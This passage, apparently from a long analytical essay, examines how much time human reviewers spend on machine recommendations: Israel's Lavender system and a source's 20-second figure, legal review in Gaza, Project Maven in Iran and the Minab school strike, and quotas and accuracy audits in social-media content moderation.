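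In *Expedient or Reckless*, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues that the two accounts can largely be reconciled. Elliott suggests that the military correctly describes what the tools are for and how targeting ought to work, while the unnamed officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. On this reading, a tool built to help analysts was in practice used to validate targets, which fits the reply's emphasis on directives. Elliott also observes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds, but I think this is weak evidence for the figure because a general denial could easily leave out one detail.

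The accounts still conflict on whether the army authorised reliance on Lavender's lists. The officers said it did, but the military denies that this was ever its policy. The answer determines whether analysts who checked only for a male voice were following the rules or breaking them.

### Unnamed witnesses and later reporting

Brian Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, objected in a published exchange with Elliott that readers cannot judge the credibility of unnamed sources, and that Elliott was in effect accusing a military of war crimes on hearsay. Elliott replied that such witnesses have good reason to stay anonymous, and that many of their claims match the military's own. The matching claims are mostly about what the tools do, and none of them covers how long anyone spent on a target.

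In a late 2025 podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone, and has sometimes had twelve. Several officers described the male-only check, but only B. gave the 20-second figure, and other officers could hardly have confirmed how long B. took. Abraham also has to submit articles on security matters to Israel's military censor, who can delete passages, and the law forbids the magazine to reveal what the censor removed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether B. said anything else that would change the meaning of the figure.

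B.'s testimony is more believable because his account of his own conduct reflects badly on him, and because he defended the machine, which someone who only wanted to discredit it would probably not have done. He had come to believe that killing Palestinians on this scale would endanger Israelis in the long run, which gave him a motive for speaking but no obvious reason to invent a review time.

The Guardian and +972 reports drew on the same testimony, so the Guardian's did not independently confirm +972's. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, and The Conversation described the two reports as based on the same sources. News reports soon made the evidence look broader than it was. UPI, for example, wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the +972 report.

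Better corroboration came in December 2024 from a New York Times article, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military again denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

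Three days later the Washington Post published its own investigation, Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024). Two people told the Post that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

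The Post also reported that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official said that "everything was treated as the same". This bears on Mimran and Dahan's argument, because a later reviewer who does not know that a name came from Lavender has less reason to ask whether anyone checked it.

All three outlets protect their sources, so some of these people may also have spoken to Abraham. Even so, the later reporting supports B. well on what some reviewers checked, though much less on how long they took. According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, and even three minutes is nine times B.'s estimate. The Post's range may cover different units, different weeks or a larger part of the process. Whatever the reason for the difference, 20 seconds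 cannot be treated as the typical review time for the whole military.

It is also unclear how long the male-only check lasted. "E.", another of the six officers, said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. By that account, it ended at about the time when, according to the other officers, the army approved automatic use of the lists. One of them said that the military did not extend its home-tracking software to everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. In the 2025 interview, Abraham said that for many months the only supervision was the check for maleness and the collateral damage estimate.

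Outsiders cannot resolve these differences. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that finding concerns the quality of the recommendations more than the time people spent reviewing them.

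### What the twenty seconds add

B.'s figure is a round-number estimate, from memory, of how long he personally spent on one stage. It has become more general as people have repeated it. Mimran and Dahan call it an "average duration", although no one had calculated an average. An authorised Spanish abridgement, Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), gives it as the time that human personnel in general spent on each target, whereas the English original attributes it to one source. A later commentary in +972 Magazine says that "intelligence officers", in the plural, admitted to 20 seconds. Readers of these versions would reasonably take the number for a finding about the whole operation.

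Twenty seconds is more than enough for the check B. described, since anyone can recognise a male voice in less. The figure therefore gives no reason to doubt that he did the check, though people usually cite it as proof that no real check took place. Twenty seconds is too short for a careful reading of the intelligence on each person, but B. had already said that nobody required one, so the figure corroborates his testimony and adds little to it.

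B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". A reviewer who listens only for a male voice will approve every one of them. If these cases made up more than half of the errors, the check could have removed fewer than half, and a list with 10% errors would still have had more than 5% after review. B. would have approved the same men if he had spent ten minutes on each voice instead of 20 seconds. An officer who used the 20 seconds to confirm who was holding the phone would have caught far more errors.

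B. rubber-stamped recommendations of men, because nothing he looked for could have led him to reject them. He did not rubber-stamp every recommendation, since he could reject one if he heard a woman.

The figure also does little to explain why the review was so short. If "dozens" means 50 targets a day, B. spent just under 17 minutes a day on this stage. A hundred targets would have taken about 33 minutes. In an eight-hour shift, he could have spent more than nine minutes on each of 50 targets. He may well have had other duties, and he did say that the short check "saved a lot of time", but the number of targets in his own queue did not require him to stop at 20 seconds.

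The officers attributed the short reviews to pressure from superiors for more targets. B. said superiors "really shouted at us" to produce them, and five officers told the New York Times that the military encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number each day. Elliott's estimate that the military was nominating about 36 targets an hour in the opening days is consistent with this, although it covers the whole air campaign rather than B.'s work specifically.

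## Throughput in military targeting: dividing targets by reviewers

Militaries often announce how many targets they have struck, but rarely how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Without a witness like B., outsiders can still divide the reviewers' available time by the number of targets to get an implied review time. The military itself usually provides the number of targets, but outsiders mostly have to guess how many reviewers there were and whether they reviewed those targets in the same period as the strikes.

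### Ten lawyers and 3,600 targets in Gaza

Elliott applied this kind of reasoning to the military lawyers who check whether Israeli strikes are lawful. The Israeli air force said it hit 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its air campaign in October 2023, and 3,600 in the first 100 hours. The pace was fairly steady, averaging 40 targets an hour in the first 20 hours and 35 an hour after that, or 36 an hour overall.

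The number of lawyers is much less certain. Mimran had accepted 50 as a close estimate of the maximum number of lawyers that Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, had on rotation. Elliott assumed that some had not yet mobilised, others had different duties and the rest worked shifts of about 12 hours, leaving perhaps ten on duty at any time. Elliott considered this estimate generous.

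Elliott concluded that so few people could not plausibly have kept up a diligent review, but did not calculate the time per target. Ten lawyers reviewing 36 targets an hour would have just under 17 minutes for each. That is 50 times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, and enough for an average adult to read about 4,000 words. A lawyer could read a short file and ask a question or two in that time, so the figure does not show that real review was impossible. Elliott's doubts about the lawyers' state of mind are more persuasive, because the lawyers had to make dispassionate judgements, hour after hour, in a country that was traumatised and furious.

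Different plausible assumptions give very different results. In each row of the table, the military strikes 36 targets an hour.

| Scenario | Lawyers on duty | Share of shift spent on targets | Share of targets a lawyer sees | Time per target seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott's estimate | 10 | All | All | 17 minutes |
| All 50 lawyers work, in two shifts | 25 | All | All | 42 minutes |
| Meetings and breaks take half the shift | 10 | Half | All | 8 minutes |
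| Half as many lawyers, also with half the shift lost | 5 | Half | All | 4 minutes |
| Only a third of targets go to a lawyer | 10 | All | A third | 50 minutes |
| All 50 lawyers work, and see a third of targets | 25 | All | A third | 2 hours 5 minutes |

The estimated review time also depends on whether reviewer time is divided by targets or by bombs. The air force dropped 6,000 bombs on the 3,600 targets, so dividing by bombs gives 10 minutes per bomb under Elliott's staffing estimate.

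The last two rows reflect an objection from Brian Cox, the former military lawyer who also criticised Elliott's reliance on unnamed sources. Cox commented on Elliott's article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. Cox had taken part in thousands of these reviews and said that several had averted strikes that would have killed or injured civilians. But Cox regards reviewing every file as best practice only where there are enough lawyers, as there might be in a counter-insurgency campaign with few targets. In a larger war, Cox argued, commanders and their staff can apply the law themselves because lawyers have trained them to.

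Elliott replied that Israel defends the lawfulness of its air strikes partly by citing legal review, so it is fair to ask whether the lawyers had time to do it. Elliott also thought review should have been stricter than usual in those weeks, because atrocities have often led to further atrocities.

Cox's objection is arithmetically correct but not very reassuring. If lawyers saw a third of the targets, they had 50 minutes for each only because they spent no time on the other 2,400. The average over all 3,600 is still 17 minutes. For the targets that no lawyer saw, review depended entirely on the analysts and commanders, whom Elliott's calculation doesn't cover. Elliott's reply is a good answer to a government that cites its lawyers, but it doesn't show that the law requires a lawyer to examine each target.

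The two also disagreed about how urgent the strikes were. Cox quoted American doctrine that allows a shortened estimate of civilian harm when the chance to attack is brief. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza when the campaign began, that the main threat was from rockets, and that 3,600 sites could hardly all have been active launchers. If that is right, most of the strikes could have waited, and the military was short of time largely because of the pace it had chosen. This seems a more serious criticism than the 17-minute figure, because it holds whether there were ten lawyers or 25.

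Elliott accepted that the military had probably validated some targets before the war, such as launch sites in repeated use, though these would still have needed an up-to-date estimate of civilian harm. A lawyer might need five minutes to update a familiar file and an hour to review a new one. An average of 17 minutes per file would allow for both if about four in five files were familiar.

### Maven and the American exercises

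The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones and many other sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a strike can proceed. Image-recognition models label possible targets in a video feed and put a yellow box around them. People check the labels, and a user can then compare the available weapons and order a strike without leaving the program.

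The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system through a series of exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a brief on a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, describes one from 2020. A program scanned satellite images of a base in North Carolina, picked out a disused tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

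Manson also reported in February 2024 that one officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

Eighty approvals an hour is what the officer could do, so it is probably closer to a peak rate than to an average. It also excludes rejections. An officer who rejected one item for each one approved would decide 160 an hour, spending 22.5 seconds on each. The rate also depends on what the officer was checking. A trained soldier may need only a few seconds to confirm that an object in a photograph is a tank, but much longer to establish whether anyone still uses it.

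The higher rate does not have to mean less scrutiny. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose that each target took 100 minutes, three of them for analysis. If software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still spend three minutes analysing each. The officer's rate rose only 2.7-fold, which less time spent gathering data could easily explain. But people sometimes notice a contradiction while they are gathering data, and they lose that chance when the data arrives already combined.

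Saving time on gathering can explain at most about a 33-fold rise in throughput per person. Any further rise would require people to spend less time analysing each target. Probasco (2024) reports a much larger change in *Building the Tech Coalition*. With Maven and roughly 20 people, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

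If Cukor's 3% applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people doing only analysis. Twenty people could do at most a third of that. The comparison is very rough, since Cukor was speaking loosely about military intelligence in general and many of the 2,000 may have had quite different jobs. But it suggests that software has taken over some of the analysis as well as the gathering, which would make it more important to know what the remaining 20 people check.

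Probasco adds that army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. If the 20 people in the cell split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That time would fall to 18 seconds if only five of them had the authority to decide, or to 36 seconds if all 20 did but every decision needed two people. Twenty may be the wrong number to divide by, though, because the leaders' hope is for firing units in general.

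A "decision" here includes dismissing a target as well as choosing one, and many dismissals might be very quick. If the 20 people dismissed 900 items in 30 seconds each, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. That may or may not be enough, but it is much longer than 72 seconds. The 1,000 decisions are also a goal, so the 72-second figure is closer to an employer's handling-time target than to a record of actual review times.

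A quick confirmation may check very little, as an event in Syria shows. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger, a farm labourer named Barakat, told NPR that he and his friends were on their way home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, and reviewers could have found the mistake only by learning who was inside, not by checking the label again.

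CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour. It cites evidence about productivity, such as the comparison with the 2003 cell, but gives no error rates. Shabibi goes further, arguing that there is no evidence Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven in the first 24 hours to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. A reported total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days would be about 340 a day on average.

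A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one strike every 86 seconds, but that interval would equal the review time only if one person had reviewed every target, one after another, on the day of the strike. Twenty people on duty around the clock would have had 29 minutes for each target, and 200 people nearly five hours. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but they are spread throughout the US armed forces and intelligence agencies, and most presumably had no part in choosing targets in Iran.

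A bigger problem is that much of the review probably took place long before the war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who distinguished targets that appear during a war from "deliberate" targets, which analysts select in advance. The United States has compiled its list of deliberate targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A former senior defence official similarly said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building years ahead, under several layers of oversight, and that it might then go unexamined until someone considers a strike.

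A team that approved five targets a day for 200 days would have a list of 1,000, and the military could strike all of them in one day without shortening any of the reviews. Strike counts from the first day of a planned war are therefore the worst ones to use for estimating review time, even though that day usually produces the most dramatic figures.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions, so many of the people who worked on the first day's air strikes would have done that work in the days before.

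Some reviews were probably more hurried. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported that planners had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, so reviewers had a much larger database to check. In a long campaign, a military also uses up its prepared list and relies more on newly found targets. Strikes per day then become a better guide to decisions per day, though they still leave out the targets that reviewers rejected.

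According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has since said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before its developers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds, but this is the software's capacity, and people may examine only some of what it processes. Manson concludes that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check. That may well be true, but it is a journalist's judgement from interviews and doesn't follow from the two capacity figures.

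It is unclear how many of the Iranian targets were machine recommendations. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, a language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If analysts had put most of the first day's targets on the list years earlier, AI may have ranked them or matched them with weapons but not proposed them. The officers who approved the strikes would then have been reviewing other people's work as much as a machine's.

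American officials have answered such concerns by stressing that humans decide. In a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war, wrote on 11 March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That would be true even if an officer approved every recommendation without reading it. Cooper added that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. The statement does not make clear which processes he meant. It would matter a good deal if checking recommendations were one of them.

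At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Albergotti reported a related warning in March from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, that people might come to rely too much on the machine's output and cut short their own review. Neither warning included a review time from the war in Iran.

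### The school in Minab

One strike from the first day has received far more scrutiny than the others. American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the strike had killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school acquired its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with data on targets, still classified the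 building as military. Officers reportedly used that classification to prepare the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence.

A US government analyst recorded the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, but used a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

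Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing CNN's sources, that senior commanders bypassed a different warning, alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. The commanders were therefore warned that the data were old, but not that the building had changed, because the analyst who knew this could not reach them.

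The database entry did not mention the school, so a reviewer who read it for an hour would have learned no more about the school than one who read it for 20 seconds. According to Just Security, the lawyers' review would also have missed the error if it relied on the same classification.

The images are a more doubtful case. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that they were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019, when the walls and play area were already there. A patient reviewer might have noticed these features, but people familiar with the process told Albergotti that reviewers had little reason for doubt unless they compared the images with earlier ones.

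A quick check of a different source would have been more likely to catch the error. The school had been on the internet for years, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Some targeting experts now want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

If CNN's sources are right, haste still played a part, but it would not show up as a short review time for this target. Commanders who skip the re-verification of old data save time across the whole list. Each reviewer can then spend a normal amount of time on each entry, and a log of those reviews would look normal. Re-verification, which would have caught the error, has no review time because nobody carried it out.

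The US military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. An average review time for the campaign would mean little unless readers knew whether it included vetting.

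The law does not set a minimum time either. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. According to Just Security, it is hard to reconcile that standard with the use of years-old data about a fixed building when public satellite images showed its new use. A UN mission later found grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, and cited the school, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

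The role of AI in the strike remains unresolved. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. The wrong classification in the database is years older than the war, which fits these accounts but does not rule out a smaller role for AI. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old classification without verifying it, the system could have given the error a false appearance of analytical confidence. A reviewer who saw the building on Maven's map, among targets that software had assembled from dozens of sources, might reasonably have assumed that its classification had been checked recently.

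The military's own findings might settle this, but it has not released them. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April, and that by early July Central Command had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that this was not an omission, because the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that in October, while the inquiry was still unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we still would not know what that person examined before deciding.

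### Targeting with a "human by exception"

In all these cases, a person is at least supposed to approve each target. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a British plan for "human by exception" targeting, under which people would deal only with exceptional items. Most items would then have no review time to measure.

Dividing reviewers' time by the total number of targets is misleading when a system refers only some of them for review. Suppose a system handles 1,000 items in an hour and refers 50 of them to five reviewers. The reviewers have 300 minutes between them, or six minutes per referred item. An outsider who knew only the totals would calculate an average of 18 seconds per item and might accuse the reviewers of rubber-stamping, although they had examined 50 items at some length and never seen the other 950.

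The arrangement's safety would depend mainly on how the software selected exceptions and how often it was wrong about the items it did not refer for review. The school in Minab had been in the database as a military building for years, so software that relied on the same database might not have flagged it as an exception.

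## Quotas in content moderation

Outsiders usually have to guess how long military reviewers had for each target. Review times are better documented in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove. Moderators have described how quickly they were expected to work, and sometimes what happened when they were too slow.

### How a post reaches a moderator

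A post usually reaches a moderator because a user reported it or because a classifier, software that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, flagged it. Users and software together flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook, according to Barrett's New York University report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020). Researchers have also worked on using classifiers' risk scores to decide which posts people should review first, according to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025).

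*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes the routine at the Phoenix office of Cognizant, a Facebook contractor. A moderator clicked "resume reviewing" and posts arrived in no particular order. The moderator decided whether each post broke the rules and, if so, selected which rule.

Only posts that software flagged come with a machine recommendation. When a user reports a post, the moderator is checking another person's complaint, so a careless decision doesn't rubber-stamp a machine. The share of posts that software flags varies by offence. Of the content that Facebook removed or covered with a warning in early 2020, its software had flagged 88.8% of the hate speech before any user reported it, but only 15.6% of the bullying and harassment. Those percentages, which Barrett reproduces, may include posts that software removed with no human involvement, so they don't show the mix of posts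 in moderators' queues. The quotas that moderators have described apply to a whole queue, whether software or users flagged the posts.

### The targets moderators have described

Employers measure moderators by the number of items they decide, their average handling time and their accuracy. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) describes how Sama, another Facebook contractor, tracked handling time at its Nairobi office. A clock started when a moderator opened the first item, and each week managers compared the moderator's average handling time with a target of 50 seconds.

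The table adds figures from a 2017 Guardian investigation, republished in The Irish Times as *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, and from two accounts of work for TikTok. *Behind TikTok's boom* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022) is based on interviews with nine moderators in Colombia. *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026) studies eleven workers in London.

| Period | Employer and platform | Reported figure | Kind of figure | Source |
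|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook moderators | Often "just 10 seconds" per decision | Moderators' estimate | The Irish Times |
| From 2017 | CPL in Dublin, for Facebook | 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift | Target, as a former moderator recalled it | Barrett |
| 2019 | Cognizant in Phoenix, for Facebook | Under 30 seconds per item, up to 400 items a day | One moderator's pace | Newton |
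| 2022 | Sama in Nairobi, for Facebook | 50 seconds per item | Target | Perrigo |
| 2022 | Teleperformance in Bogotá, for TikTok | 900 videos a day, about 15 seconds each | Target | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Before August 2025 | TikTok in London | 1,000 videos a day, later 172 an hour | Target | Gebrekidan |

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. A moderator in Kenya told the NZ Herald he had to watch a new Facebook video roughly every 55 seconds, which is close to Sama's target. The London rate of 172 videos an hour comes to 1,204 in seven hours. A TikTok moderator quoted in Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* said she had once been expected to watch 1,200 a day. The Dublin figures are less consistent, because a moderator who took a full minute over each item could review only 480 in an eight-hour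 shift, not 600.

Some reports describe even faster reviews. In *The worst job in tech* (Weber and Seetharaman, 2018), a former Facebook moderator says she reviewed as many as 8,000 posts a day. Over eight hours without a break, that is one post every 3.6 seconds, enough time for an average adult to read about 14 words. *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, by the campaign group Foxglove, puts the time for a decision at "as little as six seconds". That figure describes the quickest decisions, so it does not conflict with an average of 21 seconds.

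Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged moderators to take as much time as they needed. Newton likewise found no formal quota in Phoenix, but managers there asked a moderator to explain why his daily count had fallen into the 200s. In an interview for PBS's *Facebook moderators battle hate speech and violence*, Newton described a "goal" of about 15 seconds for images and 30 for videos. A company can truthfully deny having a quota even when its contractors' staff know how fast they have to work.

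A target from one queue is a poor guide to a whole platform. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators in 2020. If each had decided 600 to 800 items a day, five days a week, together they would have averaged 6.4 to 8.6 million decisions a day, two to three times the volume of flags that Barrett reports. Some queues had much lower targets. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language posts in Dublin, at first had a target of 60 to 80 a day.

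*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a study from April 2026, still used the Dublin target to set the review rate in a simulation of moderation on Twitter. It divided Barrett's 600 to 800 items by eight hours and adopted the upper result, 100 an hour or 36 seconds per tweet, because tweets are short. That is a sensible guess, but it relies on one man's memory of a job he began in 2017, at a contractor for a different platform.

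### Nine hundred videos in a shift

A moderator in Bogotá, whom the Bureau calls Álvaro, worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks. His target of 900 videos in seven working hours allowed 28 seconds per video. Counting the breaks as working time would give 36 seconds. Álvaro put viewing time at about 15 seconds per video, which left an average of about 13 seconds for choosing a policy, loading the next video and anything else.

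If a moderator has to watch a whole video, its length and the playback speed set a minimum feasible time. TikTok's London moderators had to watch whole videos, and mostly did so at double speed. Suppose the same rule applied to Álvaro and one video in five lasted three minutes. At double speed, each of these 180 videos would take 90 seconds to watch and perhaps 10 to decide, for a total of 18,000 seconds. That would leave 7,200 seconds for the other 720 videos, or 10 seconds each. At normal speed, the long videos alone would take nine and a half hours, so he would have to skip through them or miss the target.

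Employers make some allowance for the length of the content. Another moderator, who reviewed videos of up to a minute, had a target of 200 to 250 videos a shift, which allows 101 to 126 seconds per video, assuming the same hours and breaks.

The London target of 172 videos an hour leaves 21 seconds per video, enough to watch 42 seconds of footage at double speed if the decision takes no time. Gebrekidan reports that moderators also had one minute to check the policy guidelines, which is nearly three times the time available per video.

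A quota limits only the average time per item, so it does not show how moderators divide their time. In Dublin, some of the worst images came back hundreds or thousands of times, and a moderator who has already deleted an image can recognise it almost at once. Deciding quickly on copies leaves more time for harder items, such as a threat in ambiguous slang.

### Time targets and time spent

A quota does show what the employer rewards. Álvaro could earn a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of his salary if he met his targets for output, timekeeping and accuracy. He once received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" because he had watched only 700 videos in a shift, and it cost him that month's bonus. Over seven working hours, 700 videos is an average of 36 seconds each, about eight seconds more than the target allowed.

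Actual review times can be much shorter than the available time. The Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week at under 30 seconds each, or at most 12.5 hours of review. If he worked a 40-hour week, an outsider who divided his hours by his decisions would get 96 seconds per decision, more than three times his actual review time. Newton does not explain the difference, though breaks, training, rule changes and questions to colleagues would account for some of it.

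A log could also count time as review time when the moderator was not looking at the item. One Bogotá moderator had a phobia of videos in which people ate live animals, and when one appeared she would cover her screen and wait 10 seconds. Another paused a video of child abuse, went outside for a cigarette and came back a few minutes later. Barrett cites a Bloomberg report that many moderators in Austin, Texas, listened to music or streamed films while they worked.

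According to Wootton-Cane's sources, TikTok tried to measure activity more directly in London, with software that calculated a "utilisation rate" and penalised moderators who did not move the mouse or touch the screen within fixed time limits, whatever they were reviewing. A moderator who watched a long video closely without touching the mouse or screen could therefore score worse than one who kept moving the mouse.

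### What accuracy audits measure

Employers try to stop moderators from rushing by auditing a sample of their decisions. In Phoenix, Facebook selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions each week. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff checked some of that employee's work. The target was 95% accuracy, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Barrett gives a general goal of 98%.

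Accuracy here meant agreement with the auditors. If a moderator rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason, that counted as an error. Miguel pointed out that if the moderator and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. Moderators could also dispute their errors, and a former moderator in Tampa estimated that he had got two thirds of his overturned.

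A weekly sample of 50 is too small to judge one person fairly. A moderator who is right 97% of the time will score below 95% in about one week in five by chance. Pooling results across a site largely solves this problem, but it doesn't catch mistakes that auditors share with moderators.

Audits could expose rubber-stamping if they scored machine-flagged posts separately and compared the moderators' accuracy with the classifier's. A moderator score of 92% would be good evidence of real examination if the classifier was right about only 60% of the posts it flagged, but not if it was right about 92%. The published scores combine all kinds of post and omit the classifier's accuracy, so they cannot show whether moderators are rubber-stamping.

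### Whether shorter times go with more errors

In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that moderators made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases. That figure covered the whole company, and he did not break it down by review time.

Comparing sites also gives little evidence on whether haste causes mistakes. The Phoenix site's accuracy score was about 92%, at under 30 seconds per item. Two moderators at CPL in Dublin, where the target was 30 to 60 seconds, said they lost their jobs because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s. Lower accuracy at the faster site would fit with haste causing mistakes, but the two sites handled different material and had different auditors, and the scores of two dismissed workers do not establish an average for Dublin.

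Zaicev's account is more useful because his target changed. When CPL moved him to another building, it rose from 60–80 posts a day to 350. Over an eight-hour shift, the time available per post fell from 6–8 minutes to 82 seconds, and he said quality declined. But he also lost daily contact with the Facebook specialists who had been teaching him, and his new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or extremist groups. Before the move, he had time to visit the gym and the games room, so he had not been using the full six minutes per post.

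According to Zaicev, moderators under this pressure typically left up posts that perhaps should have come down. If a classifier had flagged those posts, the moderators were overruling it. Haste can lead moderators to reject the machine's recommendations as well as accept them, and a moderator who dismisses every flag without reviewing the post has an override rate of 100%.

*HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that protects moderators by softening hateful comments, for example by hiding who the target is or paraphrasing the insults. Two of the four groups took longer than the others, but their decisions were not noticeably better. Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, with no significant difference. However, the groups differed in what the software showed them, and the experiment did not test the effect of a quota. A platform could run a much better test with its own records,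 by changing the quota for some moderators and auditing their decisions on comparable machine-flagged posts.

### Since AI began taking the first decision

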